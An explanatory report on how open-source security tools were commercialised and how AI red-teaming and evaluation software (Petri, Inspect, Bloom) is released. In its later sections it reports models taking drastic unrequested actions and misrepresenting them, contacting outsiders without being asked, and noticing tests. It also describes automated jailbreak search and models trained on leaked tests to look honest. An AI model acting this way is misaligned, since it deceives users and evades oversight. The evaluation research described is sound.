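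Nessus was also easier to close because it had few contributors. Programmers normally own the copyright in what they write, so a company needs their permission to release their work on new terms. When a user asked whether Tenable had permission from all the copyright holders, Deraison answered "Yes." Getting permission from hundreds of contributors would have been much harder.

### OpenVAS, the fork that survived

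Tenable could not withdraw the GPL code it had already released. By 18 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, there were two rival projects based on that code (Fendley, 2005, *GPL Nessus Forks*). Tim Brown announced the fork that became OpenVAS, according to Linux Magazine's *Exploring the OpenVAS vulnerability scanner*.

Greenbone, the German company that now develops OpenVAS, writes that OpenVAS was the only one of several Nessus forks to remain active. Even so, the project did little in 2006 and 2007 beyond tidying up the existing code. Version 2.0 arrived in December 2008, more than three years after Deraison's announcement. Internet News' *OpenVAS Charts Its Own Forked Course* (2008) reported that by then the project was no longer trying to keep up with Nessus.

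Two small firms involved in the fork, Intevation and DN-Systems, had already been developing client tools for Nessus, mainly with funding from the German government's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). People from both firms founded Greenbone in 2008 to turn OpenVAS into a business. Greenbone sells a commercial scanner, and BSI says the agency's support brought many features and tests from that product into the free edition. Greenbone's *The Company* now claims more than 100,000 users.

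OpenVAS therefore went from depending on one company to depending on another, Greenbone, which decides what to keep for its paying customers. OpenVAS users are still better protected than Nessus users, because they have the source code and a public agency has paid to put improvements into the free version.

### Snort's free engine and paid rules

Martin Roesch published Snort in 1998 and in 2001 founded Sourcefire, which sold appliances and management software built around Snort. Sourcefire's *2010 Annual Report* says that many customers started with the free program and upgraded to the paid products, so Sourcefire had a good reason to keep the engine open.

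In March 2005, however, Roesch (2005) announced in *Rules licensing changes* that Sourcefire would release its new rules under a licence that prevented other companies from reselling them. Subscribers would get new rules immediately, and registered users who did not pay would get them five days later. Unregistered users had to wait for the next release of Snort, as Steffens (2005) confirmed that October in *Checkpoint Acquisition and the future of Open Source Snort*.

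Roesch argued that rules were expensive to write and that competitors were selling them without sharing the cost. *License change clarification* (Roesch, 2005) put the cost of the research team at millions of dollars a year. Whenever the team added a rule, it ran the whole set through more than 6.8 million tests, which took over four hours on up to 15 machines. The team also wrote its own attacks from sometimes sketchy descriptions of new flaws, so that a rule would be ready before criminals had a working attack.

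In January 2007 the delay for free users grew to 30 days, which *Changes to the Sourcefire VRT Rules Subscription* (Guiterman, 2006) attributed to "contractual obligations with key partners". A subscription cost $29.99 a year for personal use, and business prices started at $399. Users could still write rules themselves or use a separate free set from the community. But a rule that arrives after 30 days is little help against a flaw like Heartbleed, which attackers tried to exploit within a day.

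The split between engine and rules also gave Sourcefire an advantage over competitors. At least 15 companies built Snort into their own products, according to an estimate in CRN's *Sourcefire Has Big Plans For Open-Source Snort*. They could copy the engine, but they needed Sourcefire's permission to resell its new rules.

### Check Point's bid and Cisco's purchase

The day after the Nessus announcement, the Israeli security company Check Point announced a deal to buy Sourcefire. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers for national security risks, reviewed the deal. FBI and Defense Department officials strongly objected because the Pentagon and other security agencies used Snort, according to Globes' *Analysts*. On 6 February 2006, the committee told Check Point that it would open a full investigation (Fox News' *Israeli Software Company Abandons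 Takeover Plans Over U.S. Security Concerns*). Check Point dropped the $225 million bid on 23 March, even though its lawyers had offered conditions that its executives thought onerous (Redmond Channel Partner's *Check Point Abandons Snort Purchase Due to U.S. Security Concerns* (2006)).

Access to Snort's code can't have been the main concern, since anyone could download it. According to Fox News, Check Point would also have acquired Sourcefire's patents, the source code of its other software and its staff's expertise. The committee was protecting government computers, and it has no authority when the buyer is American. Many US agencies stopped buying from Sourcefire while the bid was pending, and the company spent years trying to win them back.

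Cisco completed its purchase on 7 October 2013, paying $76 a share. The total was about $2.7 billion, including incentives for staff to stay (Cisco, 2013). This was 12 times Check Point's offer. Roesch became chief architect of Cisco's security group. Cisco planned to build the Snort engine and rules into its own firewalls.

When Cisco announced the deal, Roesch promised developers that Snort would always be free (Network Computing's *Cisco Buys IPS Specialist Sourcefire for $2.7 Billion*). He had made the same promise in 2005, in the message that defended charging for rules, but it had never included prompt access to those rules.

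### Suricata and its foundation

Victor Julien, a Dutch programmer, worked on snort_inline, a fork of Snort. Sourcefire added some of the fork's technology to Snort but rejected many other ideas from outside, according to a fellow developer's FOSDEM talk, *Suricata insights innovations and future directions* (2025). Mostly because of those rejections, Julien began writing a new engine, which became Suricata.

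In October 2008, a grant from the US Department of Homeland Security launched a nonprofit, the Open Information Security Foundation (OISF), to build an intrusion detection engine from scratch. TaoSecurity's *DHS to Fund Open Source Next Generation IDS/IPS* (2008) reported the grant and welcomed it, but would have preferred to see the money go to a free alternative to Snort's rules. This was a fair criticism, because the Snort engine was already free. OISF released its engine, Suricata, under the GPL in July 2010, with further money from a Navy command and security vendors (Dark Reading's *DHS Releases Intrusion Detection Software*).

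Homeland Security reduced OISF's funding every year, so OISF needed another source of income. The GPL requires a company that sells a product containing a modified Suricata to publish its changes, so OISF sells a different licence to companies that want to keep their changes private. OISF's *Memberships* lists the price as $95,000 a year for gold members and $200,000 for platinum members. Some members don't need the licence, such as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which pays because it regards Suricata as a common good, according to the FOSDEM talk.

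OISF's *Consortium* names two platinum members, Amazon Web Services and Proofpoint, and nine gold members, including ANSSI, Juniper and Verizon. At list prices they would pay about $1.26 million a year. That is most of the foundation's income if it is still near the $1.5 million that Lucidodata's *Open Information Security Foundation* gives for 2024. Losing one platinum member would reduce the foundation's income but would not stop its work.

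The foundation owns Suricata and has a board of directors. Its staff discuss plans with users in public, including at an annual conference. Members get licences, training and publicity, but the published benefits do not include a board seat. The weak point may be conflicts of interest. Matthew Jonkman, a founder and board member, also ran Emerging Threats Pro, which supplied detection rules (Internet Evolution). Proofpoint, one of the foundation's two largest members, later bought Emerging Threats, so it has a business in the rules that Suricata needs. According to Siviq's copy of the 2024 tax filing, the foundation has neither a conflict-of-interest policy nor audited accounts. Such copies can be wrong (Lucidodata's shows expenses of zero), but a funder should ask the foundation about both.

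Suricata is still growing. Version 8 came out in July 2025, and OISF's *Suricata Newsletter for June 2026* (2026) announced a new member, Aviatrix, and plans to hire more developers. It also says that the team used to find most security problems itself through Google's OSS-Fuzz, but now most arrive in reports that outsiders have written with AI tools. Some of these reports are valuable, but there are so many that the team is changing its procedures to avoid too much strain.

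### How companies gained control of the tools

The programmers who created Nessus and Snort also founded the companies that took control of them, so "capture" is a strong word for what happened. But each company put its commercial interests first when it changed the terms of a tool that users had come to depend on.

Tenable could change the licence because it had the necessary rights to all the code. Under a more permissive licence than the GPL, any company can put the code into a closed product without asking. OISF sells a second licence to Suricata, so it must also have broad rights to the code. In principle it could close future versions, much as Tenable did. The main safeguard is that OISF is a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to keep the engine free to use.

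A company can also acquire an open-source tool by buying the business that owns it, as Cisco did with Snort and a later owner did with Metasploit, a tool for testing attacks. Cisco could have had the Snort engine for free, but a buyer also gets the tool's name, the staff who understand the code and any data that the licence does not cover.

Companies can also hire the maintainers, which is hard to object to. Pouvesle and another volunteer, George Theall, joined Tenable after contributing to Nessus, and a salary presumably gave them more time for the work. But two of the people best qualified to lead a fork then worked for the company it would compete with.

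Charging for data is the least visible method, since the engine stays open and keeps running. Sourcefire needed no one's permission to sell new rules its own staff had written. Software for testing AI models can be split the same way, because the program that runs the tests may be free while its users depend on someone else for new tests.

The companies' best defence is that they paid for work volunteers had not done. Investors had put more than $54 million into Sourcefire by May 2006, according to Converge Digest's *Sourcefire files for IPO*, and the company lost money in each of its early years. In 2010 it spent $18.8 million on research and development across all its products, more than 12 times OISF's total income in 2024. Deraison reports that Nessus 3 was often five or even ten times as fast as its predecessor and also ran on Windows and Macs. He also says closing the code improved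 the software, because users could no longer diagnose crashes themselves and Tenable had to build proper diagnostic tools, which helped it find a bug it had long been trying to find.

This is good evidence that the tools needed paid staff, but much weaker evidence that Tenable had to close its engine. OISF's own developers wrote about 85% of the changes to a recent version of Suricata, which also suggests that paid staff were needed. But Sourcefire left its engine open, sold rules and appliances, and had revenue of $223.1 million in 2012 (Docoh). OISF sells licences and gives the program away. All three had to charge for something, but only Tenable closed its source code to users.

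### What a fork needs besides the code

Nessus's open-source licence was not enough to give users a working replacement within months. Several groups had the same code and the same right to use it, but all except OpenVAS gave up. OpenVAS had programmers who already knew Nessus, and an agency was already paying some of them. It needed a new name, and a US nonprofit, Software in the Public Interest, held its web domain. It also needed its own checks for new flaws, because Tenable had restricted the use of its plugins. Greenbone's founders wrote many of the additional checks (Greenbone's *Our History*).

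All this took time, and a scanner without new checks becomes less useful each time researchers discover a flaw. Tenable reduced the harm by continuing to fix Nessus 2, but it had no obligation to, and Fyodor didn't expect it to keep doing so for long.

Forks can help users even if they never replace the original, as snort_inline did when Sourcefire adopted some of its work. But the prospect of a fork did not change Tenable's mind, and when Sourcefire refused their ideas, Julien and his colleagues wrote a new engine. They needed a government grant and 21 months to reach a first release. Both OpenVAS and Suricata relied on public money before they had enough customers or members to pay their developers. A fork of an AI testing tool would need a similar funder, and AI companies would need a reason to let outsiders use it on their models.

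## Metasploit and AI red-teaming software: publishing tools that can also be misused

An administrator can use Nessus to learn that a server probably has a certain flaw. Metasploit, a free collection of working attack code, lets the same administrator prove the flaw exists by breaking into the server, but anyone else who downloads it can break in too. Software that searches for ways to make an AI model misbehave is likewise useful to both defenders and attackers, so its developers have to decide how much of it to publish.

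### Metasploit and its sale to Rapid7

HD Moore, a security researcher, started Metasploit in 2003. Its users combine an exploit, which gets into a machine through a particular flaw, with a payload, the code that runs once they are in. Because the two are separate, someone who writes an exploit for a new flaw can use it with existing payloads. Commercial products such as Core Impact and Canvas did much the same for customers who could afford them. Metasploit was free, and Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit* describes it as controversial at first. The obvious worry was about "script kiddies", attackers who can run other people's tools but can't write their own.

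Moore soon had the same complaint as Deraison at Nessus, that companies used the code without contributing to it. In Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing* (2008), he describes a vendor that sold laptops with Metasploit installed, just to show that its own product could detect the attacks. Another company used the code as a reference for a competing product and advertised that product to people searching for Metasploit. Neither sent back a single bug fix. Moore and his two co-developers therefore released version 3.0 under a more restrictive licence. Two years later both colleagues had left, and the licence was limiting what newer contributors could do with the code. Moore switched to the BSD licence, which lets anyone put the code into a closed product. He expected "commercial abuse" but thought the project could now survive it.

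The project lacked time. When HD Moore announced its sale to the security company Rapid7 in *Metasploit Rising* (2009), the last stable release was almost a year old, and hundreds of new features still needed testing. Rapid7 paid for five full-time developers and promised to keep the licence. On the project's mailing list, Moore said the deal was more like Sourcefire's purchase of the free antivirus program ClamAV than what had happened with Tenable and Nessus.

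Rapid7 kept the core framework open and sold editions with extra features, such as a graphical interface. According to Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, monthly active users rose from about 22,000 before the sale to about 120,000. Rapid7 (2014) reported that the number of code contributors rose from 17 in 2009 to about 150 in 2014. These figures come from the owner, but they are evidence against the fear that volunteers would stop giving their work to a company that could sell it.

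### What defenders and attackers gain

A break-in is much better evidence of a flaw than a scanner's warning, which may be a false alarm. A break-in can persuade a manager to pay for repairs or a software maker to admit that the flaw is serious. After installing a patch, a tester can run the same attack again to check that the patch worked.

Public attack code also helps people who write detection rules. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents software that converts such code into rules for searching a network's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, Python attack code was public a median of 22 days before the first published rule. Converting that code automatically might have given defenders protection about three weeks sooner. Standard logging records nothing useful from about 40% of the 14,933 attack programs in the paper's collection, which limits the method.

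Publishing an attack tool gives attackers working code they would otherwise have to write, and the publisher can't take it back. In April 2017 a contributor recorded the network traffic from EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the recording went online. The next month the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. After a blogger suggested that WannaCry's makers might have learned from the recording, Rapid7 took the recording down, but anyone could already have copied it. In *Metasploit the Power of the Community and EternalBlue* (2017), Rapid7 said that to its knowledge WannaCry contained no code from Metasploit's own EternalBlue module, and that the benefits of sharing generally outweigh the risk.

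### Evidence on published attack code

The largest study of that trade-off is the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). It covers almost 60,000 flaws added to the CVE list from 2017 to 2020, using patching records from nearly 500 organisations and attacks detected by security sensors. Attack code was public for 6.5% of the flaws, the sensors detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. The sensors detected attacks on 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 out of 6.5) but less than 3% of the others (2.4 out of 93.5). Among the attacked flaws, those with public code had almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

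When attack code came out before the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. The exact number matters little, because it grows with the length of the period studied, and it was 47 days in an earlier volume. Cyentia also looked for benefits to defenders and found none. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose attack code came first and 53 days to fix the rest, and detection rules for the first group also arrived more slowly.

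Cyentia rejected only two other explanations for the 98-day shift, that early code speeds up patching and that it speeds up detection, although it says it ruled out all of them. Neither deals with confounding, where some third factor attracts both attackers and people who publish code. Heartbleed, for example, exposed so many important servers that it would have interested both groups whoever published first. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since researchers sometimes publish code for a flaw because attackers are already using it.

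The study also has smaller problems. Many sensors depend on detection rules like Snort's, which are easier to write when the attack code is public, so the sensors may miss more of the attacks that use private code. The repair times start from the day a flaw became public, when some flaws with early attack code may not have had a patch. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied the patching data.

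In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared software flaws that discoverers immediately made public with flaws they first reported privately to the software maker or security vendors. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks on the immediately publicized flaws started sooner and spread faster, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. They infer that publicity made firms defend themselves faster. However, discoverers choose how to announce a flaw, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

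Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) studied Metasploit itself in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*. They ran its exploits against a decoy machine in a laboratory, recorded the traffic, and searched for the same patterns in four years of data from about 50 similar decoys in 30 countries. Attacks peaked the day after Metasploit released a new exploit and stopped within a day or two. This pattern looked more like the work of organised groups with many machines than that of script kiddies.

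The main filter kept only patterns whose busiest day fell within five days of a release, so it would have produced a burst near a release whatever the attackers did. Short bursts also appeared with a looser filter, which required only that a pattern first appear within two days of a release. But there were few attacks in total, and some began before the release.

Attackers often exploit flaws without waiting for anyone to publish code. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2023. Attackers began exploiting 97 of them before there was a patch.

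Publishing working exploit code before a patch exists probably makes attacks happen sooner. Nobody has measured how many additional attacks it causes, and the 15-fold difference is almost certainly too high an estimate, because the flaws with public code were already more attractive targets. The evidence against publishing code after users have had time to install a patch is much weaker.

### How coordinated disclosure became the norm

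Security researchers arrived at a similar rule through years of argument with software makers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes full disclosure, in which the discoverer of a flaw publishes everything immediately, from coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer tells the maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix. Full disclosure can give attackers a head start. But if the discoverer tells only the maker and never publishes, the maker has little reason to hurry and users never learn that they were at risk.

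Coordinated disclosure needs someone to pass on reports, especially when one flaw affects several companies. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes with affected vendors and publishes advisories, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

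Coordinated disclosure also needs a deadline, or the maker can delay forever. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security firm, uses a timetable like that of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. The maker has 90 days to issue a patch. If it meets that deadline, users get 30 days to install the patch before the details are published. For a flaw reported on 1 March, the maker has until 30 May, but if the patch comes out on 1 May, the details follow on 31 May. Cyentia's data show that organisations are slow to install patches, which supports allowing the additional 30 days.

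The norm is stronger in some places than in others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that Chinese firms disclose fewer flaws and that 44% of their CVE entries come from the database VulDB, which issues them on behalf of researchers. The surge in flaws found by AI has also made the timetable harder to keep. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company will pace its reports to what maintainers "can actually absorb."

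### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments nearly required a licence for coordinated disclosure. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. A participant in the later renegotiation recounts in The Hill that in 2013 its members extended the controls to systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software" and to related technology. They were mainly targeting surveillance tools.

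In 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to put the change into effect. According to SC Media's *Unsuitable Addendum*, an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would have needed an export licence before telling the company about it, and possibly another before discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Published research was exempt, so reporting a flaw privately would have been harder than posting the details online.

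Security companies and researchers protested, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate. A first attempt failed in December 2016. A year later, the members agreed to exemptions for research, described in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018). According to CyberScoop, people who report flaws or respond to attacks no longer had to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. The exemptions depend on what people use the software for, whereas the original wording covered software based on what it does, which is the same whoever runs it.

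### Software that searches for a model's weaknesses

A jailbreak is a way around an AI model's safeguards, such as its filters and its training to refuse harmful requests. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks in order to report them, and they increasingly automate the work. A program generates many attempts, sends them to the model, scores the replies and builds on the attempts that came closest to succeeding. The same program can be used by a safety team to find gaps before release or by a criminal to get help with a weapon.

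Publishing a program that searches for jailbreaks is in one respect riskier than publishing a Metasploit exploit. An exploit attacks one known flaw and fails on a patched machine, whereas a search program can find new jailbreaks after the model's developer has blocked the old ones. Withholding the program's results therefore achieves little if the program itself is public. But the developer can run the same program first, and it usually has far more computing power than an outsider.

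Transluce's founders promised in their launch letter to release their tools as open source and to try them in public on open-weight models before working with companies and governments. The letter sets no rule for tools or findings that people could misuse. Transluce has since trained small models that found jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics in every frontier system it tested. Its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* reports this result in one sentence, without the prompts.

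### Four release choices

Full publication is easiest to defend when a tool tests for behaviour that nobody could exploit to cause harm. Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model questions another and a third scores the transcripts, as open source in October 2025. It tests for tendencies such as deception and flattery, and a criminal gains little from knowing that a model flatters its users. Petri can also test whether a model cooperates with harmful requests, and publishing those tests carries more risk.

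Developers of tests for hacking ability often publish the software but hold back some of the test material. *MobileCybench* (2026) measures whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in 13 open-source mobile applications. Its developers released the applications, 495 automatic checks, and the program that runs the test. They withheld the attacks the agents wrote, the logs of those runs, and examples of newly discovered flaws that the applications' maintainers hadn't yet fixed. They plan to add these examples as the fixes come out. This approach applies coordinated disclosure to a test, and it works because most of the dangerous material stops being dangerous once the flaws are fixed.

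A third option is to give the sensitive part only to people with a good reason to have it. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) studies attacks on AI customer-service agents, which are supposed to follow company rules on matters such as refunds. The public release omits the details of the attacks, but trusted parties whom the attacks might affect can ask for them. The weakness is that the researchers decide whom to trust. A company with a vulnerable product clearly qualifies, but a journalist or a rival researcher who doubts the result may not.

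The most cautious choice is to report weaknesses privately to the company, as many researchers do before they publish anything. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), for instance, acknowledges that people could misuse its red-teaming system, and its developers first reported the weaknesses the system had found to the model providers.

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that private reporting of jailbreaks works badly. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for such reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used the email address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for model issues to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The report included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon as evidence, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both do jailbreak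 testing and would benefit from the changes they propose, but the companies' published rules support much of their case.

Anthropic has stricter rules for biological tests than for cyber tests. Its bounty programme for jailbreaks on biological, chemical and similar weapons admits only approved researchers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone and requires no such agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

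Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over its hacking abilities. That may explain the timing, but there is also a good reason to be stricter about biology. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once users have installed the patch, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the AI company has blocked the prompt that produced them. This justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, but not permanently banning people from saying that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division.

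Other researchers want to build the missing reporting system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that each provider let outsiders report flaws anonymously, track their reports, and test without legal risk if they follow agreed rules. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Like any reporting channel, it depends on companies' willingness to respond.

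### Models that nobody can patch or recall

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can fix the flaw and get the fix to users. Getting the fix to users is easier for a model that runs only on its developer's computers than for ordinary software, because the developer updates one system and every user has the new version. By contrast, organisations in Cyentia's data took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software.

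Jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. They exploit something the model learned from enormous amounts of text, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, as there was in OpenSSL. Google has given this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if they are right, a company that can block most attempts within days still has good reason to want early warning of the rest.

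The developer of an open-weight model can't make people accept a fix. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version indefinitely, remove its filters and train away its refusals. Telling the developer about a flaw 90 days before publishing it may improve the next model, but the delay doesn't protect the public from copies already in circulation. It is better to look for dangerous abilities before the developer releases the weights, but outsiders can do that only if the developer gives them access.

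### Tests that leak into training data

AI testers have another reason for secrecy that Metasploit's developers never had. AI developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a test published this year may be in the training data for next year's models. A model trained on the questions and correct answers can score well by reproducing the answers, and its developer may not have intended this or even noticed it.

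Suppose an evaluator writes 200 scenarios that tempt a model to lie and publishes 150 of them. A model that lies in 20% of such situations would normally lie in about 40 of the 200. If training has taught it to be honest only in the published scenarios, it will lie in about 10 of the 50 private ones, and its overall rate will fall from 20% to 5%, although it is just as dishonest in situations it hasn't seen. An evaluator who had published all 200 scenarios would not detect this, but one who scored the published and private sets separately would find rates of 0% and 20% and know that something was wrong.

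A Metasploit exploit stops working once the software maker has read it and repaired the flaw, but a model trained on a published test may pass and still have the problem the test was meant to find. A reader commenting on Transluce's launch letter added that an evaluator who runs a private test for companies also knows how many attempts each company made. The number matters because a company that tries 20 versions of a model and reports only the best score may have been lucky.

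Evaluators can still publish the program that runs a test and the rules for scoring it, while keeping some scenarios private or writing new ones for each model. Writing new scenarios adds to a nonprofit's costs, however.

### What secrecy costs people who want to check a result

An outsider who can't see a test has to trust that whoever ran it used realistic scenarios and didn't score a harmless answer as a lie. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay from Transluce, argues that the data from tests of behaviour should be open for this reason. Readers could then notice behaviour the evaluator missed and challenge conclusions the data don't support.

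Defenders also lose time when researchers don't release their code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software and found that 36% had released no usable code. To protect a system against an attack in one of these papers, a defender must first rebuild the attack from its description, and a capable attacker may do that sooner.

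How much secrecy limits outside scrutiny depends heavily on what is kept secret. Anyone can rerun *MobileCybench* on a model of their choice, even though they can't read the logs behind the published scores. But outsiders can't check anything in a jailbreak report covered by a non-disclosure agreement. The company alone decides how serious the jailbreak is, often by criteria it doesn't publish, and it has an interest in rating it as minor. Outsiders also can't tell whether the fix worked.

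Evaluators could reduce the problem without publishing anything dangerous. A second organisation, independent of the first and of the company, could run the private test and examine the transcripts. Before using the test, evaluators could also publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single question. If they released the test years later, readers could confirm that it was the one used for the original score. Until then the public would rely on two independent groups, which is weaker than checking the result directly but much better than relying on the company.

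## Inspect and Petri: open-source test software for AI models

Inspect is a free framework for evaluating AI models. Petri is a free tool, built on Inspect, that uses AI models to improvise test conversations and score them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect in May 2024. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and passed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Government institutes, nonprofits and AI companies all use this software, so an outsider can run the same kind of test as a company. However, an outsider using Petri usually has to pay AI companies for the models that do the testing.

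### How Inspect runs a test

Two groups testing the same model can get different scores because they word questions or mark answers differently. The UK AI Security Institute cited the lack of shared measurement standards when it launched a common library of tests for Inspect.

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's online guide to the framework, divides an evaluation into three parts. The dataset holds the questions, each with a target, which is either the right answer or a guide to marking. The solver is the procedure that gets the model's answer, and it can be anything from a single request to a long task with tools. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

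An older edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* illustrates this with a test of whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry", and a model that answers "the bucket" has given Hannah the outdated belief that Noah would have. A tester could write the whole evaluation in a few lines:

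```
@task
def false_beliefs():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("stories.json"),
        solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and has the model criticise and revise it. Suppose the final answer is "Hannah will try the pantry, not the bucket." A scorer that required an exact match would reject this answer. One that searched for the word "pantry" would accept it, but would also accept "She won't think of the pantry." The scorer used here therefore gives the answer and the target to a grader model, which marks the answer correct. If the model gets 45 of 50 stories right, its accuracy is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.04. The standard error measures how much the score would vary with a different set of 50 stories.

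The model under test grades its own answers unless the tester chooses another grader. This may do little harm for questions about sweaters and pantries, but it is a poor way to test whether a model lies.

Some tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises, need no grader. The tester hides a secret string, the flag, on a computer, and the model has to find it by running commands. Inspect runs the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's machine. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. The tester can cap the number of messages, the time and the cost.

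Inspect logs scores and transcripts, so another person can check whether a low score came from the model, a bad grader or a broken sandbox. It comes with more than 200 tests and works with more than 20 model providers and with open-weight models on the tester's own hardware. With a closed model, though, it records only what the company's interface returns.

### How Petri improvises a test

A tester might want to know whether a model working as an office assistant would report its employer's wrongdoing. With Inspect alone, someone would have to invent the company, write its emails and documents, and build the tools the assistant uses. Petri uses other models for most of this work.

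The tester writes a seed, a short description in ordinary language of the scenario and the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the standing instructions for the target, the model under test, and invents tools for it, such as one that sends email. Then it plays the user. For example, it might ask the target to summarise some documents. The documents don't exist, so when the target tries to open one, the auditor makes up the contents, including a memo about illegal dumping. If the target emails a regulator, the auditor makes up the result. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

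A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the guide to the current version. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattering the user or doing something dangerous, citing particular messages to justify each score. Petri's developers call such a run an audit, but it is an evaluation because it doesn't check any claim by the company.

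### What the launch study found

Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds for the October 2025 launch. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had some of the highest scores, at 0.42 to 0.44. Scores for deceiving the user were much lower, and the highest was about 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model showed some misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025).

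In scenarios like the one about the office assistant, several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic's researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Taking away the model's explicit freedom to act on its own made the largest difference, lowering GPT-5's score from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Models also sometimes reported companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the sea. The researchers suspect that these models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

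Anthropic called the scores "very provisional". It said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual situations, that the auditors were limited by the abilities of current AI systems, and that the metrics did not capture everything people want from a model. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its first-place ranking harder to interpret. Anthropic sensibly recommended reading the transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores. A low average score may only mean that the auditor didn't try the right thing, and a transcript in which a model deceives its user is a reason to investigate regardless of the average.

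Anthropic's tool had also ranked Anthropic's own model first. The follow-up study in *Petri 2.0* (2026) addressed part of this problem. It used 181 seed scenarios and two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to produce 362 conversations with each target model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, about equally well. Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Two of the three judges came from Anthropic's competitors, so Claude's good result is less likely to be due to bias in a Claude judge. But Anthropic still supplied the scenarios and the scoring instructions.

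The new study also warned against treating a score as a rate of bad behaviour. A model that lies outright in half of the scenarios that tempt it to, and never otherwise, would have an average score of 0.10 if 20 of 100 scenarios tempted it and 0.20 if 40 did. A customer can use the scores to rank models that faced the same scenarios, but not to predict how often a model will lie.

### Bloom, Dish and version 3.0

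Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released Bloom, a companion to Petri that measures one behaviour at a time. The tester describes the behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an example of it. Bloom then generates many scenarios, plays each one out with the target, and has a judge score the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the percentage of conversations that score 7 or more. Unlike Petri, Bloom doesn't roll conversations back to look for worse behaviour, which makes these percentages easier to compare. They still depend on the scenarios, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the configuration with any result.

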